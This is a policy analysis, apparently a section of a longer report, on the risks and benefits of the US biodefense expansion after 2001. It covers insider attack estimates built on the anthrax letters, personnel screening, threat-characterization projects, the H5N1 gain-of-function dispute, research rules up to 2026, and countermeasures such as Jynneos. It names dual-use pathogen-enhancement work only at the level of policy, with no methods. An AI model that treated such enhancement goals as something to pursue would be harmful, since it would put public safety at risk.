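The next step adds 24 percent more people, matching the growth in CDC's access approvals between 2004 and 2008, and leaves each person's risk unchanged.

| Over 25 years | Low end | Central estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected attacks with 10,000 people | 0.03 | 1 | 5.6 |
| Expected attacks with 12,400 people | 0.03 | 1.24 | 6.9 |
| Average wait for one additional attack | About 4,100 years | About 104 years | About 19 years |

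On the central estimate, the chance of at least one attack in 25 years rises from 63 percent to 71 percent. The additional 2,400 people did not keep their access that long, since approvals have fallen well below their 2009 level. If they had access for ten years, they would have added about 0.1 expected attacks. That is a modest increase if the attack is on the scale of the one in 2001. It would be much more serious if the insider used a contagious virus, but only a small share of these people work with one.

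The calculation has weaknesses that the interval does not capture. It treats maintenance staff and senior scientists as equally likely to attack. It also starts counting in the year of the attack, which tends to exaggerate the rate. There are no known insider attacks with a select agent in the United States from 2002 onward. A count of zero gives a central estimate of zero, but the top of the 95 percent interval is still about 3.7. The same figures apply if the letters were not an insider's work, so doubts about Ivins lower the upper limit only from 5.6 to 3.7.

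The assumption of a constant 10,000 people matters more. Cole, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center, reports an estimate of about 700 people with ready access just before the attacks and more than 14,000 by 2008. In Scientific American, Ebright gives a similar 20- to 30-fold increase, to about 15,000 people, and calls each of them "a potential source of an attack like the 2001 attack". Registration records suggest that the 2001 figure of 700 is much too low, but its implications are still worth working out.

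If 700 people had access for the 20 years before the letters, the rate would be one attack in 14,000 person-years. With 14,000 people, the country should expect about one insider attack a year, but it has gone about 25 years without one. Either many more than 700 people had access in 2001, or a single attack is a very poor guide to the rate, or the new safeguards worked extremely well. The first two explanations are enough to explain this without the third. If the 2001 rate of four attacks per million person-years is roughly right, Ebright's 15,000 people would produce an attack about once every 17 years, compared with once every 25 years for 10,000 people.

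### Would screening have caught him?

The Army had information about Ivins in 1980 that might have kept him out. About a year before the Army hired him, he revealed a dangerous side to a psychiatrist. He later gave her name on disclosure forms, but background investigators never interviewed her or looked at her records, CBS News reported. The behavioral panel concluded that his history would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance, and therefore from access to anthrax. In 1987 he put question marks beside some questions on another form, and nobody seems to have followed up on those either.

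Hindsight makes these signs look clearer than they were. The panel did not try to profile a bioterrorist, and none of its members believed that such a profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). Its 14 recommendations dealt more with diligence. Employers should examine medical records more thoroughly, and applicants for a clearance should have to consent to their release, The Washington Times (2011) reported. The panel also wanted better training for background investigators. These steps might well have worked with Ivins, because the information already existed and someone only had to ask for it.

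The safeguards the government added after 2001 are less promising. In its security check for select agent access, the FBI looks mainly for disqualifying facts such as a criminal record. Ivins had broken into sorority houses and stolen a fellow researcher's notebooks years earlier, but he is not known to have been charged, so he would probably have passed.

The Army went further in 2003 with a "biosurety" program, which tracks pathogen stocks more closely and requires staff who enter the secure rooms to have regular medical, mental health and behavior screening, including checks on their prescription drugs. Those checks should have caught something, because Ivins took antipsychotic and antidepressant medication in varying doses from 2000 until his death. He still worked at the institute when the program began, but it apparently did not flag him as a danger over the next four years. Days after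 his death, a spokesperson acknowledged that officials might not have known about his problems because they relied partly on employees' own reports.

In 2008 Scientific American reported that the institute required psychological screening only of researchers who admitted to a past suicide attempt. This seems inconsistent with the regular mental health screening ProPublica described a few years later. The Army may have tightened the program after Ivins died, or the two articles may use "screening" in different senses. In either case, Ivins is the closest thing to a real test of the early program, which seems to have failed.

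Several people outside the Army's screening system knew a good deal about Ivins's mental state. He had described his paranoia to a former colleague, and in 2001 he wrote to her that a therapist he had seen earlier wanted to have him jailed. Another therapist told a court in 2008 that he had plotted revenge with poison as far back as 2000. Confidentiality probably kept some of this from his employer. But confidentiality is also valuable, because if scientists lose their jobs for seeking treatment, fewer will seek it, and the Army would know less about the people who need watching.

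Screening a large workforce for a very rare danger also produces mostly false alarms. If one person in 10,000 were a future attacker, and a test caught 80 percent of attackers but wrongly flagged 5 percent of everyone else, screening 10,000 people would flag about 500 harmless people for an 80 percent chance of finding the attacker. These numbers are invented, and any real test would probably do worse. Peters doubted that psychological screening "would have picked up Bruce". Cole supported such measures, with some respect for privacy, but accepted that monitoring can never fully protect against a clever wrongdoer.

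Rules about how people work avoid some of this problem because they don't require anyone to be diagnosed. In 2008 the Army was considering a "buddy system" that would stop researchers from entering laboratories alone. Ivins was alone during all of his unexplained hours, so the rule would have removed the opportunity that prosecutors described, unless he had found an accomplice. The commercial laboratory in the Midwest happened to work in a similar way. Its staff worked side by side during the day and always in pairs on the few nights they stayed late, and they billed every minute to a contract. Investigators relied on those habits to rule the laboratory out.

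Closer inventories would probably have helped less. Investigators found 14 withdrawals from the flask before the attacks that Ivins's log did not record, but only by reconstructing years of notebooks. Even an accurate log has limited value, because a very small sample of bacteria can multiply into a large one. GAO called inventory control "a formidable if not impossible task" with the technology of 2009. After Ivins's death, federal regulators spent two weeks inspecting the whole institute. Their findings about its records contributed to the Defense Department's decision to suspend the institute's operations during a check of its stocks.

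Nobody had evaluated any of these personnel programs when GAO reported in 2009. GAO recognized that intrusive screening can make scientists less effective, and it suggested testing the procedures against a range of possible threats to see which were worthwhile. It warned that agencies would otherwise keep adding rules on subjective grounds.

Without that evaluation, the insider part of the third premise remains unsettled. Screening would need to cut the average risk per person by about 19 percent to offset a 24 percent increase in people. That seems achievable, since routine calls to the references on Ivins's own forms might have excluded him. But attacks are too rare for anyone to confirm a cut of that size by counting them, so the government would have to test the safeguards directly, for example by checking how often investigators follow up on the names and records that applicants provide.

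## Defensive research that creates new dangers

Accidents and insiders are dangerous because of the pathogens laboratories already hold. The critics' fourth premise is that some biodefense research also created new dangers. Much of this worry concerns threat characterization, defensive research that examines what a weapon could do, sometimes by making part of it.

Scientists working on a countermeasure look for something that stops a disease. In threat characterization, they ask whether an enemy could make a particular weapon and how well it would work. Sometimes the most convincing way to find out is to make the weapon. Routine dual-use research has a different purpose, such as learning how a virus spreads, and its potential for misuse is a by-product.

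These kinds of work can be hard to separate in practice. Late in 2003 Mark Buller, a virologist at St. Louis University, disclosed that he was working on a deadlier form of mousepox, a relative of smallpox. He wanted to defeat known ways of making such viruses more lethal, but that required making a more lethal virus first. In Mother Jones' *The Next Worst Thing*, Richard Ebright, who later organized the microbiologists' letter to NIH, compared this to NIH funding "a research and development arm of Al Qaeda". Buller defended the work but conceded that when a government spends so much on a problem, people start to lose sight "of what is practical".

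### The secret projects revealed in 2001

A week before the September 11 attacks, the New York Times revealed that American agencies had been running secret projects on biological weapons. In Project Jefferson, the Pentagon planned to engineer a vaccine-resistant form of anthrax that Russian scientists had reported making, to find out whether the American vaccine would work against it. In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet, without live agents. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency tested whether a small team could assemble a production plant from commercial equipment without attracting notice.

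Intelligence and defense budgets paid for these projects, which began in the late 1990s, so, like the anthrax letters, they can't be a result of the post-2001 biodefense expansion. After the disclosure, the Pentagon announced that it would finish Project Jefferson and classify the results.

The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center at Fort Detrick is a better test of the premise, because post-2001 money clearly paid for it. The Department of Homeland Security, created after the attacks, built the center, which is one of three BSL-4 projects at Fort Detrick on GAO's 2009 list. One part of the center works on tracing the source of an attack, and another characterizes threats.

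Shortly before, James Petro, an official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, had called for a federal "threat assessment" facility to study topics with "limited implications for the general bioscience community, but significant application for nefarious scientists". Petro was unusually frank in conceding that this kind of threat characterization would be more useful to an attacker than to medicine.

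When the center's plans became public in 2004, three specialists warned that some of the work could amount to weapons development in the name of threat assessment, and that other countries would certainly see it that way. One of them, James Leonard, had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty banning biological weapons. The department replied that the work was defensive and that it would review projects for compliance with the treaty. Nobody has publicly shown that the center broke the treaty, but much of its work is secret, so outsiders have little way to check.

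### When defense looks like offense

The treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification, so whether a project is legal depends largely on its purpose. It also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes, which is why the CIA's bomblet was especially contentious. The treaty's text does not mention research, although Mother Jones describes it as prohibiting offensive research.

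Other governments can't see a project's purpose. Suppose a rival learns that the United States has secretly made a resistant strain. The same strain would be useful to an offensive program, and the convention provides no inspectors who could check the strain's purpose. The Bush administration left negotiations on inspections in 2001, partly because American drug companies did not want foreign inspectors in their laboratories. The rival may start secret work of its own, and American intelligence may then take that work as proof of an offensive program. Malcolm Dando, commenting on Petro's proposal, called this a "defensive/offensive arms race".

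Ed Hammond, who ran a group critical of biodefense spending, applied the same reasoning to work that was not secret. An Army scientist was trying to reconstruct parts of the 1918 influenza virus. Hammond said Americans might have seen this as the "smoking gun" of a weapons program if it had happened in a Chinese, Russian or Iranian laboratory. In *Biohazard*, Klotz and Sylvester (2009) concluded that the race for countermeasures might have made a bioterrorist attack more likely and international cooperation harder.

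Some historical evidence suggests that governments reason this way. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet weapons program who defected to the United States, recalled in a 1999 memoir that his colleagues believed the Americans had never given up their own program. They had, so Soviet suspicion did not depend on any real threat characterization. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian public health laboratories that had received American help, and the UN's disarmament chief said she knew of no such program. Even fairly open work can evidently serve as a pretext for a government that wants one.

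No one seems to have shown that a country started or kept a weapons program because of Jefferson or the Fort Detrick center. The claim that secret defensive work weakens the convention is plausible but mostly untested. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that secrecy about such work leaves a government with little to show others when they doubt it, and in a poor position to demand openness from them.

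Defenders of threat characterization reply that a country cannot prepare for a weapon it does not understand. Ernie Takafuji, a NIAID biodefense official, argued that limiting access to known organisms was not enough, because "the threat is the technologies". If an altered strain could defeat the anthrax vaccine, learning this before an attack would be much better. That is a good argument for Project Jefferson, because Russian scientists had already reported the strain.

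The argument is much weaker for weapons that only the defenders have imagined. There are far more possible weapons than any laboratory could test, and making one saves an attacker the trouble of inventing it. Dando warned that such work "indicates routes that people can follow". Secrecy makes the results harder to copy, but it also gives rival governments more reason to be suspicious.

### Scientists as their own regulators

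While the intelligence agencies worked in secret, most pathogen research remained open, and the scientists doing it had a large say in the rules. In 2002 the National Academies convened a committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist, to find ways to prevent the misuse of biotechnology without holding back the field. Its 17 members came mostly from biotechnology and the life sciences, and their 2004 report became known as the Fink report.

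Kelle and Dando think this membership largely explains the result. The committee considered three disputed virology experiments and found a benign interpretation of each. One was an Australian experiment that had unexpectedly produced a mousepox virus lethal even to vaccinated mice. The committee argued that publishing this result had usefully alerted other scientists to the possibility. It also named seven kinds of experiment that needed review, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. But it left the reviewing mainly to universities' existing biosafety committees and to scientists' voluntary judgment.

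The committee also asked for a national advisory board, which became the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In 2007 the board proposed that the default should be "the unfettered progress and communication of science", and that a project's lead scientist should make the first assessment of its risks. The Fink report had wanted professional societies to teach scientists about misuse, but Kelle and Dando note that systematic education of this kind still does not exist. The system therefore relied first on scientists who had not been trained to assess these risks.

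Kelle and Dando saw this as riskification, the milder form of securitization. Scientists were an audience for warnings about bioterrorism, but they also used their authority to keep the issue from becoming a security matter. They presented contentious experiments as part of the general progress of a useful field.

### The H5N1 experiments

The system's hardest test came in 2011, when two teams announced that they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin and Tokyo. Both teams used ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in influenza research. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. The teams wanted to learn whether the virus could become a pandemic strain and were not trying to make a weapon.

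NIH helped pay for both experiments, but whether that money counts as biodefense spending depends on how the category is defined. Fouchier's NIH funding came through an influenza network that NIAID had set up for pandemic preparedness. Sell and Watson's budget series excludes programs solely for pandemic influenza, but NIAID's list of biodefense priorities included influenza. The biodefense expansion enlarged the institute that helped pay for the experiments, but fear of terrorism was probably not the main reason they were done.

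The NSABB first recommended that the teams remove details that others could misuse directly. It then reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish one revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other. Influenza researchers voluntarily stopped this kind of work for most of 2012.

Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, argued that the result was very valuable because it suggested that an H5N1 pandemic was possible in nature. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and his colleague Alison Galvani thought a proper assessment would find the risks unjustifiable, and that safer methods would do more for vaccines and surveillance. They were arguing mostly about accidents. The board was supposed to consider deliberate misuse, but its discussion drifted toward accidental release because nobody could estimate how likely misuse was. Scientists can count accidents, so the shift let them use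 familiar terms to discuss an issue that had begun with bioterrorism.

The government added rules one at a time. A March 2012 policy required agencies to review certain experiments with 15 agents and toxins. If milder measures were inadequate, agencies could classify the research or end its funding (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). In 2013 the health department set seven criteria for funding H5N1 experiments of this kind. The first was that the virus "could be produced through natural evolutionary processes".

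Gerald Epstein, a biosecurity specialist whose history of these rules Kelle and Dando draw on, uses the name "No Blue Sky" for the principle that making a pathogen nature is very unlikely to produce adds the risk of an escape and brings little benefit. The same test would be useful for threat characterization if it relied on intelligence about real weapons programs instead of what nature is likely to produce. Project Jefferson would have passed, but work on a weapon that only American scientists had thought of would not.

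In 2014, CDC had several laboratory accidents, and six forgotten vials of smallpox were found in a storage room on the NIH campus. That fall the government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The accidents came from ordinary handling and storage, so they were evidence about laboratories in general rather than about these experiments. The pause was still reasonable, because a mistake with an enhanced virus could be much worse.

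In December 2017 the health department replaced the pause with a framework under which its reviewers weigh the risks and benefits of such work before the department funds it. Klotz and Koblentz called the principles reasonable but thought the review process needed strengthening.

Only four projects went through these reviews. Epstein finds that number inconsistent with surveys of biosafety professionals about how much of this research was under way. Scientists and their funders had a large say in which projects needed review, and they may have defined the scope to exclude most of them. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy that dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle. Epstein thought that without this principle, researchers could justify almost any risk by appealing to the unknown value of basic knowledge.

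### From risk to threat after COVID-19

Kelle and Dando argue that COVID-19 turned riskification into threatification, the more urgent form. Some scientists and politicians came to believe that the pandemic began with an accident at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, where NIH had indirectly funded work on bat coronaviruses. Kelle and Dando take no side on the pandemic's origin, which they think the public evidence can't yet settle. Their argument requires only that the belief became influential.

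In 2022 Congress authorized the White House science office to issue a policy binding on everyone who receives federal research money. Ebright told a Senate hearing in June 2024 that the evidence pointed to a research-related origin of COVID-19, and he and Senator Mitt Romney agreed that scientists should not regulate themselves. On May 5, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that described unregulated gain-of-function research as a danger to Americans and ended federal funding for the dangerous kind. Elected politicians had replaced scientists as the main voices in the debate, and many of them now saw science as the possible cause of a disaster.

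This account explains well who made the decisions, but it is harder to tell how much the security argument contributed to the change. Distrust of NIH after the pandemic and a change of administration could have led to similar restrictions without it. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, in The New Atlantis, offers a simpler explanation, that the issue was always political and virologists caused a crisis of public doubt by failing to grapple with this.

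The order came one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, although institutions had already prepared for the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The White House science office had 120 days to write a replacement. NIH suspended funding for the affected projects in June, but the September deadline passed without a new policy (Reason, 2025). The replacement is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

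### The 2026 policy

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that seeks any of seven effects, or has a substantial risk of producing them, if the result could seriously harm society. These include making an agent more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment, and bringing back an extinct one. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, traces most of them to the Fink report, in which scientists listed them as reasons to take care. The 2012 policy listed the seven effects in almost the same words, but it required only a review, and only for work with 15 agents. The new policy can ban funding for work with any agent.

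An independent board that includes scientists and people from law enforcement and national security will review borderline projects. An institution can lose its funding over violations and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Some self-regulation remains, because researchers still make the first judgment about their own proposals. They must now put that judgment in writing, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no concern.

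The policy still allows researchers to develop countermeasures. It also exempts purely computational work unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part, but the White House will convene a group to monitor research that combines biology and AI.

Even some people who wanted stricter rules dislike the wording. Lipsitch said that agencies could carry out the rules in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the government intended to chill all infectious disease research. She had earlier argued that viruses evolving in nature are far more dangerous than the research (Undark, *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, 2024). ASM, the microbiologists' professional society, warned that shutting down the listed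 research would hinder the response to outbreaks (ASM, 2026).

Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the ban, asked its opponents in *Headwinds and harm* for a single example of dangerous gain-of-function work that had helped to develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that scientists had learned from such research how pathogens infect people and spread. Experts disagreed about how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments, but broadly agreed about the risks. This supports a ban on the few experiments most likely to start a pandemic, but it is a poor reason to leave scientists unsure which others are allowed. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends objective criteria for deciding which research counts as high-risk.

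The policy set deadlines of October 18, 2026, for creating the review board, November 17 for the agencies to issue guidance, and January 16, 2027, for institutions to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review system exist. A full ban would need a new law, because the policy mainly governs federal money and largely does not cover privately funded research.

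NIH is separately revising its nearly 50-year-old biosafety guidelines for genetic engineering. The draft, open for comment until October 19, 2026, would extend them to all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk work, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026).

### How the same argument came to restrict research

The US government used security arguments to expand pathogen research after 2001 and to restrict it after 2020. Officials wanted to protect Americans in both periods, but the danger they had in mind shifted from terrorists to laboratories. The expansion contributed to this shift, since more laboratories doing more work gave people more reason to worry about them. COVID-19 was probably the larger cause, though, because the 2014 laboratory accidents had led only to a temporary pause.

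Scientific American's *Trump administration ousts top NIH infectious disease leaders* reports that NIH director Jay Bhattacharya now wants NIAID to move away from biodefense, which he describes as a legacy of its former director, Anthony Fauci. Scientists who had built their careers on the security argument therefore had little protection when officials began to use it against them.

In both periods, the government also acted before it had assessed the risk. After 2001, agencies built laboratories without a national plan. In 2025, NIH suspended projects more than a year before the new policy defined what was dangerous. As of December 2025, nobody had created the single body that GAO recommended in 2009.

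The new rules also let agency heads request a 30-day review of a borderline project if it is critical to national security and its potential benefits exceed its risks. The board's public reports must leave out information that might compromise national security. The ban has no such fast track and covers federal laboratories, so as written it would rule out a new Project Jefferson if the strain could cause serious harm. But outsiders would find it hard to check whether a classified project had complied.

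## What the expansion bought

The critics' fifth premise is that the benefits of the expansion did not clearly outweigh the added risks. Anthony Fauci, who directed NIAID from 1984 to 2022, argued the opposite. In 2008 he defended the new laboratories for their "many positive spin-offs" and predicted that research on potential weapons would help doctors diagnose, treat and prevent malaria, tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and newer diseases such as SARS. U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group critical of Fauci, reports his statement in *Emails detail Fauci’s controversial biodefense legacy*.

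It makes sense to expect biodefense research to help against natural disease, because deliberate and natural outbreaks call for much the same drugs, hospitals and laboratories. Bacteria also share many processes, so a drug that blocks one in the plague bacterium may block it in others. In its 2005 reply to the microbiologists, NIAID reported that its outside funding grew 270 percent for *Salmonella* research and 560 percent for *Shigella*, another cause of food poisoning, between FY2000 and FY2004. It credited biodefense money with much of the growth in research on food- and water-borne microbes. But it gave only percentages, the largest of which probably started from small sums, and an increase in research funding doesn't show that fewer people fell ill.

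Finished products are a better test. In October 2002 Fauci said that within ten years NIAID would produce a vaccine, a drug and an adjuvant drug for each of some two dozen diseases. Scientific American reported that six years later no company was manufacturing any of them commercially. An anonymous scientist told the magazine that Fauci had accepted the Bush administration's goal because he did not want another department to get the job.

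*Project BioShield* (2024) lists the products that did arrive. It is a summary by the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the health department office that runs the program. Twelve of the products work against biological agents and cover four diseases: anthrax, botulism, Ebola and smallpox, along with its relative mpox. The rest treat radiation exposure, burns, seizures and opioid overdose. The program has used more than $12 billion over 20 years, according to ASPR, and NIH and the Defense Department paid for the early stages on top of that. ASPR (2024) said on the program's anniversary that the country is "better prepared," which is probably true for those four diseases.

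### A smallpox vaccine used against mpox

The smallpox vaccine Jynneos is the best example for defenders of the expansion. Older smallpox vaccines contain a live virus that multiplies in the body and occasionally causes serious side effects, including inflammation of the heart. Jynneos uses a weakened virus that does not multiply in people. The US government began working with the vaccine's Danish maker, Bavarian Nordic, in 2002. NIH supported the vaccine through mid-stage trials, and Project BioShield then paid for late development and purchases. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2019 for both smallpox and mpox.

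Bavarian Nordic put the American investment at about $2 billion in its slides for the National Academies' *Current State of Research Development & Stockpiling of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2023). The company had its own technology and other customers, including Germany, which bought 100 million doses of its older type of smallpox vaccine in 2002 and 2003. But the United States is the only market large enough to justify developing a new one, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*. Without biodefense money, the company's newer vaccine, Jynneos, would probably not have been ready when mpox spread around the world in 2022. Gary Disbrow, the director of BARDA, the office that pays for late-stage development, credited "years of investment and planning" in a statement archived by the American Presidency Project.

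The vaccine works well. In 12 observational studies that the company reviewed, two doses prevented between 66 and 90 percent of symptomatic mpox. Its effect on the size of the outbreak is much harder to estimate, because gay and bisexual men, who were most at risk, also changed their behavior. *Public Health Impact of the MVA-BN Vaccine During the 2022 Mpox Outbreak* (Katsandres, Scheele and colleagues, 2025) compares models of the outbreak, whose estimates of the share of cases averted range from 10 percent in England to 79 percent in Washington, D.C. Scheele works for Bavarian Nordic.

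Only one model was considered suitable for the whole United States. In that model, the vaccine alone averted 8,096 cases, and the vaccine and behavior change together averted 53,499. The larger number needs correcting because it assumes that the two together prevented 64 percent of cases, which falls outside the 95 percent interval reported for that estimate, 43.8 to 60.9 percent. Applying the interval to the roughly 30,000 reported cases gives between 23,000 and 47,000 cases averted. First doses also peaked in the same week of August as cases, so behavior change probably started the outbreak's decline, and the vaccine helped keep it from coming back.

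About 60 of the 32,000 Americans with mpox died. At that rate, averting 8,096 cases would have saved about 15 lives, and averting 47,000 would have saved about 90. At a cost of $2 billion, that is at least $22 million per life. The government was buying protection against smallpox, and the use against mpox was a bonus, but the spending would be poor value if mpox were its only purpose. The company had also supplied 15 million doses to more than 70 countries by the end of 2023, and the American figures leave out any lives those doses saved.

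The government nearly wasted this bonus. About 28 million doses of the monkeypox vaccine expired in the national stockpile while officials funded a freeze-dried version with a longer shelf life. Only about 2,400 usable doses remained when mpox arrived in May 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US let 28M monkeypox vaccine doses expire*, which relays a New York Times investigation. Bavarian Nordic, the manufacturer, counted 1.4 million filled doses and enough bulk vaccine for 15 million more. Both counts are probably right, because most of the filled doses seem to have been at the company's plant. So the country benefited more from a working factory and a store of bulk vaccine than from the finished doses it had bought.

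### Anthrax antitoxins and Ebola treatments

Biodefense money also paid for nearly all of the anthrax antitoxins, but the evidence that they help is thin. Antitoxins are antibodies that block the bacterium's toxins, which antibiotics do not act on. The FDA has approved three, and stockpiling them has cost several hundred million dollars, according to *Questionable Efficacy of Therapeutic Antibodies in the Treatment of Anthrax* (Tournier, Rougeaux and colleagues, 2019). One contract, for 60,000 doses of raxibacumab, was worth about $196 million, or roughly $3,300 a dose, according to BioCentury's *BARDA awards up to $222M for anthrax and GI ARS* (2013).

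Nobody can ethically infect people with inhaled anthrax, so the FDA relied on animal studies of the antitoxin raxibacumab. In one study, 32 of 39 rabbits given raxibacumab and an antibiotic survived, compared with 24 of 37 given the antibiotic alone. If the antitoxin did nothing, chance would still produce a gap that large about 9 percent of the time. Tournier and colleagues go too far in treating this as ruling out a benefit, because a larger study might have confirmed one. They make a better case with a review of nine animal studies, covering 748 animals, in which only one study found a statistically significant benefit.

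The evidence from patients is even weaker. Only one of the three antitoxins has ever been given to a group of infected patients, according to *Development of Effective Medical Countermeasures Against the Main Biowarfare Agents*. During an anthrax outbreak among British drug users, five of the 15 patients who received one antitoxin died, compared with six of the 28 who did not. Doctors may have given it to the sickest patients, so the higher death rate doesn't show that it was useless or harmful. Timing is a more serious problem. Another antitoxin protected every monkey that received it before infection but only a quarter of those that received it 48 hours afterwards, and many victims of an attack would not see a doctor that quickly. The antitoxins might be far more useful against a strain that resists antibiotics, but the United States has never faced such an attack.

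Ebola is different because it causes natural outbreaks in which doctors can test treatments. ASPR's list includes a vaccine, Ervebo, and an antibody treatment, Inmazeb. In a trial during the outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, about a third of patients who received Inmazeb died, compared with about half of those who received an older antibody treatment. How much biodefense funding contributed is less clear than for Jynneos. ASPR does not break down who paid for what, Ervebo began in a Canadian government laboratory, and the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016 gave governments a reason unrelated to terrorism to fund Ebola research.

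### What biodefense contributed to the COVID-19 response

By 2005, the SARS coronavirus was on NIAID's list of organisms that biodefense money could support. The expansion therefore funded some of the coronavirus research that preceded COVID-19, but nobody seems to have worked out how much of the science behind the COVID-19 vaccines the expansion paid for. The vaccines depended mainly on emergency money. According to Bavarian Nordic's slides, the US spent about $30 billion developing and buying them, 15 times the slides' figure for Jynneos.

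The laboratories also helped, because scientists needed BSL-3 space to grow the new virus and the expansion had left the country with plenty of it. In 2020, NIAID's laboratory in Montana, which gained its BSL-4 unit in the expansion, tested vaccines and drugs in monkeys. Even with this capacity, the country lost weeks early that year because CDC sent state laboratories a faulty test.

The expansion's clearest contribution was legal. The Project BioShield Act created a process that lets the health secretary temporarily allow the use of products the FDA has not approved, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* explains. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached Americans through this process in December 2020. The process was one of the most valuable results of the biodefense effort, and creating it did not require anyone to handle a pathogen.

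### The case that the country became less safe

Lynn Klotz, a biochemist who works on arms control, and Edward Sylvester, a science journalist, made the critics' case most fully in *Breeding Bio Insecurity* (2009). They argue that the program's size multiplied the chances of accident and theft, that its secrecy made other governments suspicious, and that public health needs went unmet. They wanted fewer laboratories, more openness and closer work with allies. Klotz expected no major attack on American soil, because only a foreign state could manage one, and that state would face massive retaliation. He thought a natural pandemic was the more likely danger and deserved more of the money, according to Maynard's *Inside the U.S. biodefense program*.

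In their book's subtitle, Klotz and Sylvester say that US biodefense is "Making Us All Less Secure". In an article published the same week, they made the more cautious and more defensible claim that the race for countermeasures "might have" made an attack more likely.

Klotz's skepticism that terrorists could carry out an attack with mass casualties also weakens part of the argument. If such an attack is too hard for anyone but a state, it is probably hard for a lone scientist too, and the number of scientists with access matters less. Klotz and Sylvester could reply that the program gives insiders the materials and training that terrorists lack. The risk of accidents is a better argument for them, because it takes no skill to cause an accident with a contagious virus.

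Leonard Cole praised the book for putting "the burden of justification on the defenders of massive biodefense budgets". About two years later, in his Combating Terrorism Center article, he called it overwrought to claim that the country had become less safe. He may have thought that the defenders owed the public an argument and had a good enough one.

Richard Ebright's argument from numbers, that everyone with access is a potential attacker, does not depend on how capable terrorists are. His estimate of the increase is probably much too high, but he also told Scientific American that when a workforce expands quickly, its average experience and training drop dramatically, which the registration data can't show. If so, the chance of an accident or theft per person rose along with the number of people. Keith Rhodes, GAO's chief technologist, told Congress in 2007 that the country was "at greater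 risk today" of an epidemic because of the new laboratories and the lack of oversight, though GAO's report two years later was more cautious.

Critics also point out that less than 2 percent of the money went to preventing anyone from acquiring biological weapons. A vaccine protects against one disease, while securing a foreign laboratory or employing its scientists reduces the danger from everything they might make, without putting more Americans in contact with pathogens. That is a good argument for spending more on prevention, but it doesn't show that the countermeasures were a bad purchase, and the results of prevention are just as hard to see.

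### Added risk and avoidable risk

Both sides tend to treat separate questions as one. Klotz and Sylvester count laboratories, which is evidence that gross risk rose, but they conclude that the country became less safe, a claim about net risk. Cole lists new products and detectors and concludes that the country became safer from a biological attack, but the list doesn't show whether the country could have had the same products with fewer laboratories.

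Gross risk almost certainly rose, at least until about 2009. Ordinary accidents increased modestly, but how much the risk of a very large one increased is unknown. Whether the benefits exceeded the added risk depends mostly on how likely an attack was, which experts disputed in 2001 and still dispute.

The defenders' case is weakest on whether the country needed so many sites and such dangerous agents. The Jynneos vaccine contains a weakened virus, and the FDA judged its protection against smallpox mainly by comparing people's immune responses to it with their responses to an older vaccine. Animal studies supported the result, but a few laboratories could have done them. The antitoxins did need experiments with virulent anthrax, although their benefits are the least certain.

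Nobody had worked out how much space the research needed. By April 2004, NIH had announced plans for 20 times as much BSL-4 space as it already had. John La Montagne, then NIAID's deputy director, said he could not tell whether the right increase was sixfold or a hundredfold until someone finished a needs assessment.

Defenders of the expansion can reply that nobody knows in advance which research will succeed, and Cole makes roughly this point about the money. Spare laboratories also help in a pandemic, and spreading them out means that one closure does not stop all the work. These arguments justify a good deal of ordinary microbiology and some spare BSL-3 space, but they only weakly support multiplying BSL-4 space before anyone had estimated the need.

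### Why there is no net figure

Nobody appears to have published a formal cost-benefit analysis of the whole expansion. A simple one would compare the expected deaths prevented and caused each year. The deaths prevented are the yearly chance of an attack, times the deaths it would cause, times the share of those deaths that countermeasures would prevent. The deaths caused are the added yearly chance of a laboratory outbreak times the deaths it would cause. The analysis would also have to include benefits against natural disease and losses from insiders.

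Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and that countermeasures would save 30 percent of them. The expected benefit is 30 lives a year. If a laboratory outbreak would kill a million people and the expansion added a 1 in 10,000 chance of one each year, the expected loss would be 100 lives a year, and the program would do more harm than good. If the added chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be 10 lives a year, and the program would be worthwhile. The accident record can't be used to distinguish between these two risks, since even an added chance of 1 in 100 each year would probably produce no outbreak in two decades.

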